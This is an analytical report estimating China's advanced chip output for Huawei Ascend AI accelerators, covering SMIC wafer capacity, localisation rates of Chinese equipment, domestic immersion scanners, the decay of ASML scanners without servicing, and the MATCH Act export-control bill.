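If SMIC has 45,000 wafers a month, it can supply all of these products at either yield, and memory limits output, as SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI believe. If Nikkei's figure is right, SMIC can only just supply them at a 70% yield and can't at 60%. Huawei would then have to choose between making phone chips and Ascends, and more HBM wouldn't produce many more chips. The common view that China has logic dies to spare depends on the higher capacity figure or on a good yield, and there is no direct public evidence for either.

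Huawei could save wafers most easily by no longer making 910C dies at SMIC. At the 70% yield, those 630,000 dies take almost as many wafers as 2.7 million of the smaller dies. The same wafers would make enough dies for about 900,000 more Ascend 950s a year. Unless CXMT's HBM improves quickly, nearly all of these chips would have to be 950PRs.

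## Tracing Chinese output to imported machines

SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips with foreign tools that it acquired before export controls, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Chinese toolmakers supply a growing share of the equipment that Chinese fabs buy, but that doesn't mean they account for the same share of the output. A wafer has to pass through every step on the line, so a fab's output without imports depends on the step that Chinese tools cover worst.

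### Why a share of tools isn't a share of wafers

**output without imported tools = the smallest number of wafers that Chinese tools can process at any step**

Take an invented fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month:

| Step | Wafers per month that Chinese tools can process | Share of the fab's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 6,000 | 60% |
| Etching | 4,500 | 45% |
| Film deposition | 4,000 | 40% |
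| Inspection and measurement | 2,500 | 25% |
| Immersion lithography | 0 | 0% |

The average share is 34%, but this fab would produce nothing without imported tools. If it had enough Chinese scanners to process 1,000 wafers a month, it could produce 1,000 a month.

Losing the Chinese tools would also cut the fab's output by 60%, because its imported machines can clean only 4,000 wafers a month. All of the fab's output depends on imported tools, and 60% of it also depends on Chinese tools. These shares overlap and add up to 160%, so an analyst can estimate how much output would remain without one group of tools, but can't divide the wafers into a foreign part and a Chinese part.

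Etching and lithography are both weak steps on SMIC's actual 7nm line. China's largest toolmaker, Naura, was still testing its etching machines there in December 2025, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). Lithography is further behind. An expert quoted in the state-run China Daily (2026) said that Chinese fabs now widely use domestic tools, except for lithography machines.

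### Machines bought, running and in storage

China spent a record $49.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 35% more than in 2023, according to the industry association SEMI (2025), though some accounts put the total at $49.5 billion. Spending hardly changed in 2025, at $49.3 billion (SEMI, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026 it was $11 billion, 7% more than a year earlier, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*.

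These totals show how heavily Chinese firms bought while they could, but not how much went into the lines that make Ascend dies, because they include packaging and test equipment and tools for every kind of chip. In 2024, China bought €8.92 billion of machines from ASML, 41% of the company's system sales, as a hedge against further controls, according to Nikkei Asia. From 2020 through 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to customs data reported by Tom's Hardware.

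China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 33% in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026, roughly half the 2024 share. China's spending is falling less steeply than its share because ASML is also selling much more to other customers. ASML expects total revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If system sales make up 70% of that, roughly their share in the second quarter, China will spend about €6.2 billion on ASML's systems, 31% less than in 2024.

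Some of the machines China bought aren't producing chips, and only those already running (the installed base) contribute to this year's output. An executive at a Japanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that Chinese customers were "buying more than they need from us". Others in the industry said Chinese companies often buy foreign tools to study how the parts fit together.

Suppose a fab runs 40 scanners, has 12 more in storage, and installs four a year. Counting all 52 would overstate its current capacity by 30%. A ban on new sales wouldn't slow the fab's growth until the stored machines ran out, which would take three years at that pace, or two years if it installed six a year.

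CXMT and YMTC have reportedly bought enough ASML machines for three years of planned expansion, so the supply would last longer if they expanded more slowly. CXMT's stored scanners could help it make more HBM, but YMTC's flash memory isn't part of an Ascend package. No similar figure appears to exist for SMIC, and the three-year estimate may not apply to it.

A stored scanner also needs a coater track, the machine that spreads photoresist on the wafer, bakes it, and develops the pattern after exposure. Fabs buy the two together because they have to match mechanically and thermally. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for these tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. If a fab stockpiled scanners without tracks, counting its scanners would overstate its future capacity.

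### What localisation rates measure

The localisation rate is the share of Chinese fabs' annual equipment purchases that goes to Chinese toolmakers. According to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026), the China Semiconductor Industry Association put the rate at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and above the official target of 30%. The rate was over 40% for etching and film deposition, 25% for metrology (the tools that measure and inspect wafers), and 18% for lithography.

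Tom's Hardware describes the 35% as a share of purchases in one article and as a share of the equipment in use in another. The second description is very unlikely to be right, because it would mean that Chinese tools rose from 25% to 35% of the whole installed base in a year. If purchases in 2025 enlarged that base by a quarter, Chinese tools would have had to make up 75% of those purchases.

Chinese toolmakers' share of the installed base must be lower, because fabs still run machines they bought when those toolmakers sold much less. The table combines SEMI's spending figures with the association's rates. The 2023 rate is the midpoint between about 10% in 2022 and 25% in 2024.

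| Year | Equipment spending | Localisation rate | Spent on Chinese tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.7 billion | 17.5% | $6.4 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 25% | $12.4 billion |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | 35% | $17.3 billion |
| All three | $135.6 billion | 27% | $36.1 billion |

Only about 27% of the tools that fabs bought in these three years, by value, were Chinese. Including older machines would lower that share.

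The 35% may be too high. *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group, puts the 2025 rate at 23.2%. With Yole's rates, the three-year share falls to about 20%. The sources may disagree partly because they define the market differently. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) reports that Deloitte China also gives a rate of 35%, but for a market of $55.9 billion. That is $6.6 billion more than SEMI counts.

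Toolmakers' revenues fit Yole's rate better than the association's. Naura, AMEC and ACM Research, three of the biggest Chinese toolmakers, sold about $7.5 billion of equipment in 2025, with part-year results scaled up where necessary. At Yole's rate, all Chinese toolmakers together would have sold about $11.4 billion, leaving $3.9 billion for the rest. At the association's rate, the rest would have sold almost $10 billion, more than these three combined. That isn't impossible, since Huawei-linked toolmakers publish little, but Yole's 23% seems the safer figure for a share by value.

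The 18% for lithography is even harder to believe as a share of spending. If China's lithography imports in 2025 were close to the $10.45 billion it spent with ASML in 2024, an 18% share would mean around $2.3 billion of Chinese machines. According to Reuters, public procurement records show that state-affiliated entities placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth only about $120 million. The average order was about 2 million yuan, while one older type of Chinese scanner cost 110 million yuan in December 2025, so most of the orders must have been for parts or small equipment. Private purchases may not appear in these records, but the gap is so large that the 18% is probably a share of machines rather than spending. Most of that 18% is packaging tools and scanners for older processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

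### Mature lines and advanced lines

Most of the progress behind these rates has been on older processes. TrendForce reports that Naura supplies more than 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28nm lines, and that ACM has won orders for cleaning machines for Hua Hong's 28nm lines. It also says Beijing's 2027 target is a 70% localisation rate for mature processes, while at 14nm the government is still seeking breakthroughs. Neither the 60% figure nor the 70% target measures the Chinese share of tools on a 7nm-class line.

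The Chinese government also requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. It hasn't published the rule, but three people told Reuters that officials have instructed companies to prove compliance through their procurement tenders. Authorities usually reject applications that fall short. They relax the requirement for advanced lines because Chinese toolmakers don't yet make everything those lines need.

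A fab could meet the rule without buying any Chinese lithography machines. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of global spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei Asia. If a new Chinese line had the same mix, it could import all of its lithography machines and still reach 50% by value by buying two-thirds of its other equipment in China. The line would still need ASML's machines to produce any chips.

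The rule may even lower output at first. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC and CXMT have both lost significant yield by using Chinese tools but have continued to use them. A higher localisation rate can therefore temporarily reduce the number of working dies per wafer, and an analyst who counts each new Chinese tool as added capacity would miss this.

### How many Chinese scanners there are

Most reports of a Chinese immersion scanner name one of two Shanghai companies, Yuliangsheng or Shanghai Aishengna. Yuliangsheng is a startup founded in 2022 and spun out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. Shanghai Aishengna is state-owned and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital.

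*SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine by September 2025. The newspaper compared the machine with the Twinscan NXT:1950i, which ASML launched in 2008. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, but neither the company nor the fabs have confirmed this.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A Reuters story carried by The Standard identified the company as Aishengna, citing a single anonymous source.

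Other reports give different numbers:

- Two days after the Reuters story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.
- All About Industries cites Chinese media as saying that Yuliangsheng would deliver six by the end of 2026.
- In September, the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

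Adding Aishengna's five machines to Yuliangsheng's 12 would probably count some twice, because the two companies look like parts of one programme. Reuters's source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, the older state-backed scanner maker, and company records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address. The figure of 12 could reflect a bigger target or include prototypes, of which the Financial Times describes several. A range of five to 12 machines for 2026 is more defensible than a total of 17.

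SMEE said at a trade show in 2026 that customers were in the final stage of validating its 28nm immersion scanner, according to a social media post that TrendForce cites. In November 2026 it exhibited new lithography systems for wafer fabrication and packaging, and said that more than 90% of the key components in the wafer-fabrication systems came from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The equipment was moving into volume production.

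These claims deserve some caution, since one of SMEE's shareholders said in late 2023 that the company had developed a 28nm machine, then retracted the statement. SMEE's most advanced scanner in regular production in 2025 was a 90nm-class model that doesn't use immersion. As with a fab, the average share of Chinese parts matters less than which parts are missing, because a scanner with 90% Chinese components can't print anything if the missing 10% includes the lens.

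### Foreign parts inside the Chinese machines

Most components of the scanners The Information described are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Japanese export controls could therefore stop the programme. Delays at Chinese suppliers have also held back production in 2026, so lifting every foreign restriction wouldn't by itself make production fast.

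The projection lens shrinks the pattern on the mask and focuses it on the wafer. The Financial Times' sources said Yuliangsheng uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but the sources said lenses might be available second-hand in China.

If the lenses do come from used ASML scanners, Yuliangsheng's output is limited by how many old scanners it can find. Some of its machines would then replace an ASML scanner instead of adding to the total. This is only an inference from the reported lens supply, though it would explain how a company could build a few machines but not a hundred.

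The laser light source is the other weak point. Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market. Beijing RSLaser is the leading Chinese developer, but reports of its progress conflict. According to the post that TrendForce cites, RSLaser supplies the high-energy laser for SMEE's 28nm scanner. Tom's Hardware describes RSLaser's laser as a prototype for 90nm and 65nm machines, generations behind what a 28nm immersion scanner needs.

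Huawei is trying to close both gaps. Its investment arm, Habo, has invested in RSLaser and Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes high-precision optics. According to Stanciuc, a Bernstein analyst told the Financial Times that Huawei was acting as the programme's project manager.

For now, an estimate that removes imported components from Chinese-made tools should probably count no new Chinese immersion scanners in 2026, because nobody has publicly shown that one can be built entirely from Chinese parts.

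### A ceiling on what the scanners could print

The number of machines sets an upper limit on how many wafers they could expose. A scanner's speed counts one pass of one wafer, and a 7nm-class wafer goes through many times:

**wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × running hours per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer**

Five machines that each expose 100 wafers an hour and run for 60% of a 720-hour month can make 216,000 exposures. If each finished wafer needs 35 exposures, the machines can support at most about 6,200 wafers a month.

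Only the number of machines comes directly from news reports. No speed has been published for the Chinese scanner, so 100 wafers an hour is an assumption. That is less than a third of the 330 an hour that ASML's current flagship can process, which seems reasonable for a machine that resembles a 2008 model. The 60% running time is also an assumption.

A comparison cited by Tom's Hardware provides a partial check on the 35 exposures. In it, a 7nm process without extreme ultraviolet light needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second layer of wiring. Nineteen is best treated as a minimum because higher wiring layers add more masks, as does the tighter wiring of N+3, the process Epoch AI expects for the Ascend 950. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

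| Assumption | Ceiling in wafers per month |
|---|---|
| Five machines, as above | 6,200 |
| 19 exposures per wafer | 11,400 |
| 50 wafers per hour | 3,100 |
| 330 wafers per hour, as on ASML's flagship | 20,400 |
| 12 machines | 14,800 |
| 25 machines, if Aishengna meets its plans for 2026 and 2027 | 30,900 |

This ceiling looks surprisingly high, and quoting it without saying what it leaves out could mislead readers. SMIC would need about 4,400 wafers a month to make every Ascend 950 die in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, if its phone chips yield 70%. Taken literally, the ceiling means that five Chinese scanners could print all those wafers, and 25 could print more than the 20,000 a month that Nikkei's sources gave for China's entire advanced output.

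### Why actual output is far lower

The first machines are for validation, not production. Engineers have to show that a scanner prints the same pattern accurately for weeks at a time, then adjust the rest of the process around it. SMIC doesn't plan to put the Yuliangsheng machine into a production line before 2027. According to TrendForce, the fabs are testing it on simpler chips for now. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, citing the same Financial Times report, instead describes SMIC as already using the machine with multipatterning to make 7nm-level chips, though that would still be a trial.

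Validation can take a long time. One toolmaker's executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE scanner had been in a customer's fab for a year and still didn't work properly. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) points out that TSMC received an early extreme ultraviolet machine in 2007 or 2008 but didn't use the technology in mass production until 2018. Chinese engineers should need less time than TSMC did, because immersion lithography is a proven technology and they can study working ASML machines.

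The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, uses ASML's history as a guide to predict a commercially viable Chinese scanner capable of 7nm between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035, according to Tom's Hardware. The news of July and September makes the early end of that range more plausible, but making five machines is much easier than making a commercially viable one. UBS puts China's lithography at about the level ASML had reached in 2004, Techzine reports.

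Pessimists about Chinese chipmaking have been wrong before. In January 2024, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that poor yields would keep SMIC from making advanced chips in commercially meaningful volumes without extreme ultraviolet machines, according to Fortune (2024). Huawei has since put the Ascend 950 on the market. But SMIC made the chip with ASML's immersion scanners, so its success is weak evidence of how well a Chinese scanner will work.

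Alignment is probably the hardest technical problem. Suppose a fab prints wires 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre, as two interleaved patterns, with 20-nanometre gaps. ASML's flagship machine has an alignment error, or overlay, of 2.5 nanometres. If the second pattern lands that far to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nanometres. With an error of 15 nanometres, the gaps would alternate between 5 and 35 nanometres, and many of the wires would touch or leak current.

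In December 2025, SMEE won a contract for an older type of scanner that prints much coarser patterns, with an alignment specification of 15 nanometres. Its immersion machine should do better, but nobody has published how much better. SMIC can reduce the alignment problem by depositing thin films along the sides of a printed pattern to form evenly spaced lines. It still needs separate exposures to cut those lines and connect one layer to the next, and each exposure has to be aligned accurately.

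Small losses add up over so many exposures. If misalignment ruined 1% of the dies at each of 35 exposures, 70% would survive. At 2%, 49% would survive, and at 5%, only 17%. These losses add to the ordinary defects that already limit SMIC's yield. A scanner can therefore run at its full rated speed and still produce few working Ascend dies.

The ceiling also assumes that all five machines work on AI chips. The Information's sources expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. If SMIC got two of the five, its ceiling would be about 2,500 wafers a month, and those wafers would also have to cover phone processors and other customers' chips.

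Even if the Chinese scanners worked perfectly, output would probably remain near zero with no imported tools at all, because a 7nm-class line also needs imported tracks, etching machines and inspection tools. Kingsemi, a Chinese maker of coater tracks, has reached the 28nm class and is working towards 14nm. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to Tom's Hardware. One of them, Nata Opto-electronic, passed customer qualification in 2020 but had sold little when it completed its project in 2024.

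JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished AI chip, so a Chinese scanner that entered full production on 1 January 2027 would not contribute to finished Ascend chips until around September. It is therefore reasonable to assume that Chinese scanners will contribute nothing to output in 2026 and close to nothing in 2027.

Chinese scanners could help sooner if SMIC used them alongside ASML's machines. A fab can keep its best scanners for the layers that need the most accurate alignment and use weaker ones for easier layers. If Chinese scanners took over ten of the 35 exposures on each wafer, the ASML scanners would have only 25 left and could handle 40% more wafers. Five Chinese machines at the assumed speed could make those ten exposures on about 21,600 wafers a month. SMIC would get the full 40% only if scanners limited its output and the two kinds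 of machine aligned well with each other.

So under a ban on new imported tools, a Chinese scanner could raise output several years before it could replace an ASML machine, though each extra wafer would still pass through an ASML scanner 25 times.

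## Estimating how long imported machines last without parts and service

Governments cannot take back the ASML scanners already in Chinese fabs, but they can stop ASML from servicing them, and SMIC's capacity would then shrink as the scanners wore out. American toolmakers already have to refuse service to China's advanced fabs, but the Dutch government still allowed servicing and repair there in April 2026, according to van Gerven (2026) in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. Current estimates of SMIC's output therefore assume that ASML's support continues.

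### What a scanner uses up

An immersion scanner gets its light from an argon fluoride laser that fires about 6,000 times a second during exposure. If the laser fires for a quarter of the year, it produces about 47 billion pulses. Each pulse slightly erodes the electrodes in the laser's gas chamber, and fabs normally have to replace the chamber after tens of billions of pulses. The light also slowly damages the lenses it passes through. Leaks of the water under the lens, and bubbles or stray particles in it, also spoil the pattern.

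The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Item | What happens to it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser gas, pure water, filters | run out or get dirty | many companies, including Chinese ones |
| Laser chamber | wears out with use | mainly Cymer and Gigaphoton |
| Projection lens | degrades slowly | Zeiss, through ASML |
| Seals, water-handling parts, wafer table | wear, leak or shed particles | ASML, though Chinese workshops could probably copy some |
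| Calibration | drifts with age and after repairs | ASML's engineers; experienced fab staff can do part of it |
| Control software | needs fixes, and new settings after repairs | ASML |

A fab with enough warning can stockpile laser chambers and seals, but it can't stockpile fixes for software faults that haven't happened yet or the experience of engineers who have seen the same problem in dozens of other fabs.

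### ASML's machines and staff in China

The often-quoted figure of 1,400 ASML machines in China comes from Shen Bo, the company's China president, who said in November 2023 that ASML would have installed "nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines" there by the end of that year, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). The figure includes measuring equipment and is now three years old.

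ASML doesn't break the total down. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* presumed that fewer than 600 of the machines were lithography tools. The article now notes that the 600 in its headline came from a mistranslation, and that Shen was talking about how many DUV machines ASML hoped to be able to build each year worldwide. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of more than 300 DUV machines running in Chinese fabs. None of these figures shows how many immersion scanners SMIC has on its 7nm-class lines.

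Servicing the machines takes a large organisation. In 2023, ASML had more than 1,600 employees in China, 12 warehouses and logistics centres, and a repair centre. Shen said customers often called in the middle of the night. Feng reports in *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions* that ASML later planned a "reuse and repair" centre in Beijing. IO+ puts ASML's service revenue at stake in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or very roughly $0.7 million to $1.1 million for each of the 1,400 machines.

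ASML says that almost every lithography system it has shipped is still in use. So with support, a scanner can last for decades, and hardly any of SMIC's would wear out within five years. But ASML has about 10,000 customer support staff worldwide, so we can't use its record to estimate how long a scanner lasts without them.

### Fabs that have already lost support

In late October 2018, the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, on its trade blacklist. American suppliers withdrew their engineers from its new plant, and UMC, the Taiwanese company developing its manufacturing process, suspended the work. In January 2019, the Financial Times reported that the plant would stop production in March, about five months after the blacklisting.

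The Jinhua case is a poor guide to SMIC, although people sometimes cite it as proof that a Chinese fab can't survive without foreign support. Jinhua hadn't reached volume production, had little time to stockpile, and lost its process developer as well as its toolmakers. Its machines were nearly new and can't have worn out in five months. The case is better evidence that a new fab can't get started without its suppliers.

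YMTC was running a large flash-memory fab when the American controls of October 2022 took effect. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines installed there. The US government blacklisted YMTC that December, and TrendForce predicted that it might have to leave the market for 3D flash memory by 2024. YMTC reportedly laid off staff in early 2023. But it stayed in the market, and in 2026 it had enough ASML machines for three more years of expansion. YMTC doesn't publish its monthly output, so we can't rule out that output fell temporarily.

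YMTC's case is a closer match for SMIC because YMTC had experienced engineers and a working production line. But it doesn't show how a fab would cope without ASML, because the American rules barred only American citizens from helping and ASML could still send other staff. Flash memory also depends more on etching deep holes, a speciality of Lam's, than on printing the finest patterns. YMTC's survival therefore suggests that a Chinese fab can manage for years without American help on etching and inspection tools, but it is much weaker evidence about scanners.

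SMIC's advanced lines have been under American restrictions since 2022, and their output has grown. More recently, the American toolmaker Applied Materials had to stop maintenance for some Chinese customers, which cost it $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce. No public figures show a fall in Chinese output as a result, though we don't know which fabs lost service.

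### A simple decay model

If a fab loses the same share of its remaining capacity every year, then:

**capacity after t years = starting capacity × (1 − annual loss)^t**

If capacity falls by 15% a year, 44% of it remains after five years. There appears to be no published loss rate for unsupported immersion scanners, so 15% is only an illustration, as are the other rates here.

| Annual loss | After one year | After three years | After five years | Time to lose half |
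|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 1 year |

A rate of 50% or more is conceivable if Chinese fabs can't run the scanners without specialist maintenance every six months. YMTC's experience suggests a rate near the top of the table, although YMTC kept ASML's support.

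One way Chinese fabs could reduce the loss is to replace failed machines with stored ones. If a fab had 40 scanners running and 12 in storage, and six of the 40 failed in the first year, the stored machines would maintain its capacity for two years. After five years, 61% of that capacity would remain.

It could also dismantle failed scanners for parts. If each dismantled machine provides enough parts to repair *k* others, the fab permanently loses only one machine out of every *k* + 1 failures:

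**annual loss = failure rate ÷ (k + 1)**

If 15% of machines fail each year and each dismantled machine provides parts to repair two others, the annual loss falls to 5%. This works well if the machines fail for different reasons. If they all need a new laser chamber, the dismantled machine's chamber is probably worn out too.

Finally, Chinese companies could take over the repairs. Some of this may be happening already, since Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese fabs have upgraded older DUV scanners through the grey market. If Chinese companies could repair half of all failures, the loss would fall from 15% to 7.5%.

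| Assumption | Annual loss | Capacity after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No substitutes for ASML's support | 15% | 44% |
| Stored parts prevent any loss for 18 months | 15% after that | 57% |
| 12 stored scanners replace the first 12 failures | 15% from the third year | 61% |
| Chinese companies repair half of all failures | 7.5% | 68% |
| Each dismantled scanner repairs two others | 5% | 77% |
| Both kinds of repair | 2.5% | 88% |

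With both kinds of repair and the 12 stored scanners, the fab would lose one machine a year. After five years it would still have 40 running and seven in storage. So even if we knew that 15% of unsupported scanners failed each year, capacity after five years could be anywhere from 44% to 100% of its starting level.

The model counts machines, so it doesn't capture the accuracy a scanner can lose long before it stops. If poorer alignment ruined an extra 0.5% of the dies at each of 35 exposures, the fab would get 16% fewer working dies even with every machine still running. However, a fab with more scanners than it needs can lose a few before its output falls. The other tools on the line wear out too, and any of them could run short before the scanners do.

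Ascend production might also fall more slowly than SMIC's total output, because SMIC could make fewer phone processors instead, if the government or Huawei was willing to accept that. If SMIC started with 20,000 advanced wafers a month and lost 15% a year, it would have about 8,900 after five years. That would still be twice what it needs for all the Ascend 950 dies in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, assuming its phone chips yield 70%.

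### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House (H.R. 8170) and the Senate (S. 4281) on 2 April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries a deadline to adopt controls equivalent to America's. If they missed it, the United States would itself impose the controls on their companies.

The original U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain any controlled American content or any chips made using American technology. That probably covers every scanner ASML makes. The U.S. government can also restrict the lasers more directly, because Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary, is based in California.

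The House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, soon replaced this text with a weaker one after allies and American technology companies objected (Reuters, *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the new text by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The table compares both House texts with the Senate bill, using the sponsors' summary in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

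| | House, 2 April | House committee, 22 April | Senate, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, with a possible extension |
| Sales of immersion scanners to China | banned | licence required, normally refused | banned |
| Servicing at the listed fabs | licence required, always refused | licence required, with no policy of refusal | banned |
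| Other tools banned throughout China by name | cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and tools for wiring through stacked dies | none | cryogenic etching |

All three versions exempt or target particular fabs. The House texts exempt existing plants that foreign companies own in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that an April revision still named five Chinese companies. The committee's text names neither Huawei nor Hua Hong, but it would still cover any advanced fab either company owns.

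Dropping the tools for wiring through stacked dies from the restrictions could help CXMT, which needs them to make HBM. It may help only a little, because the committee's text would still restrict sales to the CXMT fabs that American toolmakers already can't sell to.

For an estimate of Chinese output, the servicing clause matters more than the ban on sales, because Chinese fabs already have scanners in storage but can't stockpile service from ASML's engineers. The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines servicing to include remote help, software updates, training, calibration and installation. Without licences, then, fabs might have to set up their stored scanners themselves. If they couldn't, the 12 stored machines in the example would be useful only for parts.

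It is unclear how often the Commerce Department would grant those licences. Reuters reports that applications would no longer face a policy of denial. But a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", and the clause just before it sets a presumption of denial for sales. Depending on who runs the department, the committee's version could change almost nothing or come close to a ban, so it doesn't justify assuming a complete loss of support.

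### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act is not law as of 5 December 2026. Its supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the act would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the bill. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that the Senate's version included the act by late August and that three conservative groups were urging House leaders to pass it too.

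Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December and put the chance of rejection at almost zero as long as the bill stayed attached, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). The wording could still change, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) noted on 25 November. On 5 December, 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, which matches the Senate's bill and not the House committee's. That is a reason to expect the stricter version, but it doesn't show what the servicing clause will be.

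The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own direct appeal, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

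IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might therefore try to withdraw its support gradually, in which case its machines in China would start to deteriorate later.

Even a strict version of the bill would come too late to affect chips finished in 2026 or 2027. If the bill became law at the end of December, a 150-day deadline would expire at the end of May 2027, and the House committee's longest timetable would run until late October. Using JP Morgan's figure of eight months from wafer to finished chip, a fall in wafer starts in June 2027 would first reduce the supply of finished Ascends around February 2028. Chinese fabs could use the time before the deadline to buy more parts, a risk noted in both House texts.

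### Would a servicing ban cut output or speed up replacement?

Supporters of the MATCH Act believe China can't replace the machines soon. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China couldn't make its own chips and probably wouldn't be able to "for years to come". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar case in his endorsement of the bill. Mast's claim is true of a fab with no imported tools, but a ban on sales and service would leave the installed scanners in place, so it would affect production much more slowly.

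ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese tools. The Dutch parliament's letter warned Congress that a blockade could undermine the technological lead Congress wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Critics cited by IO+ add that Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy their scanners. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. A fab that can call ASML has little reason to let an inexperienced Chinese company repair an expensive scanner. Without ASML, the fab would have to, and the company would learn from the repairs.

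John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, answers that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry anyway and eventually push ASML out of the market. China's existing policies partly support his argument. The government already makes chipmakers buy Chinese equipment and is backing more than one scanner programme, so a ban would add less urgency now than it would have in 2018. But a ban would still give Chinese toolmakers customers with no better option, which subsidies can't easily do.

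The two sides are partly arguing about different years. If 300 DUV scanners are running in China and 15% fail each year, China would lose 45 in the first year. The 20 or so scanners that Aishengna plans to build in 2027, at the assumed 100 wafers an hour, would match the output of only about six of ASML's current flagships. That would offset an annual loss of 2%. A ban that caused annual losses of 15% would therefore reduce output for several years, even if it helped Aishengna grow faster. If Chinese repairs kept the loss near 2.5%, output would barely fall, and the ban might mainly give ASML's competitors experience.

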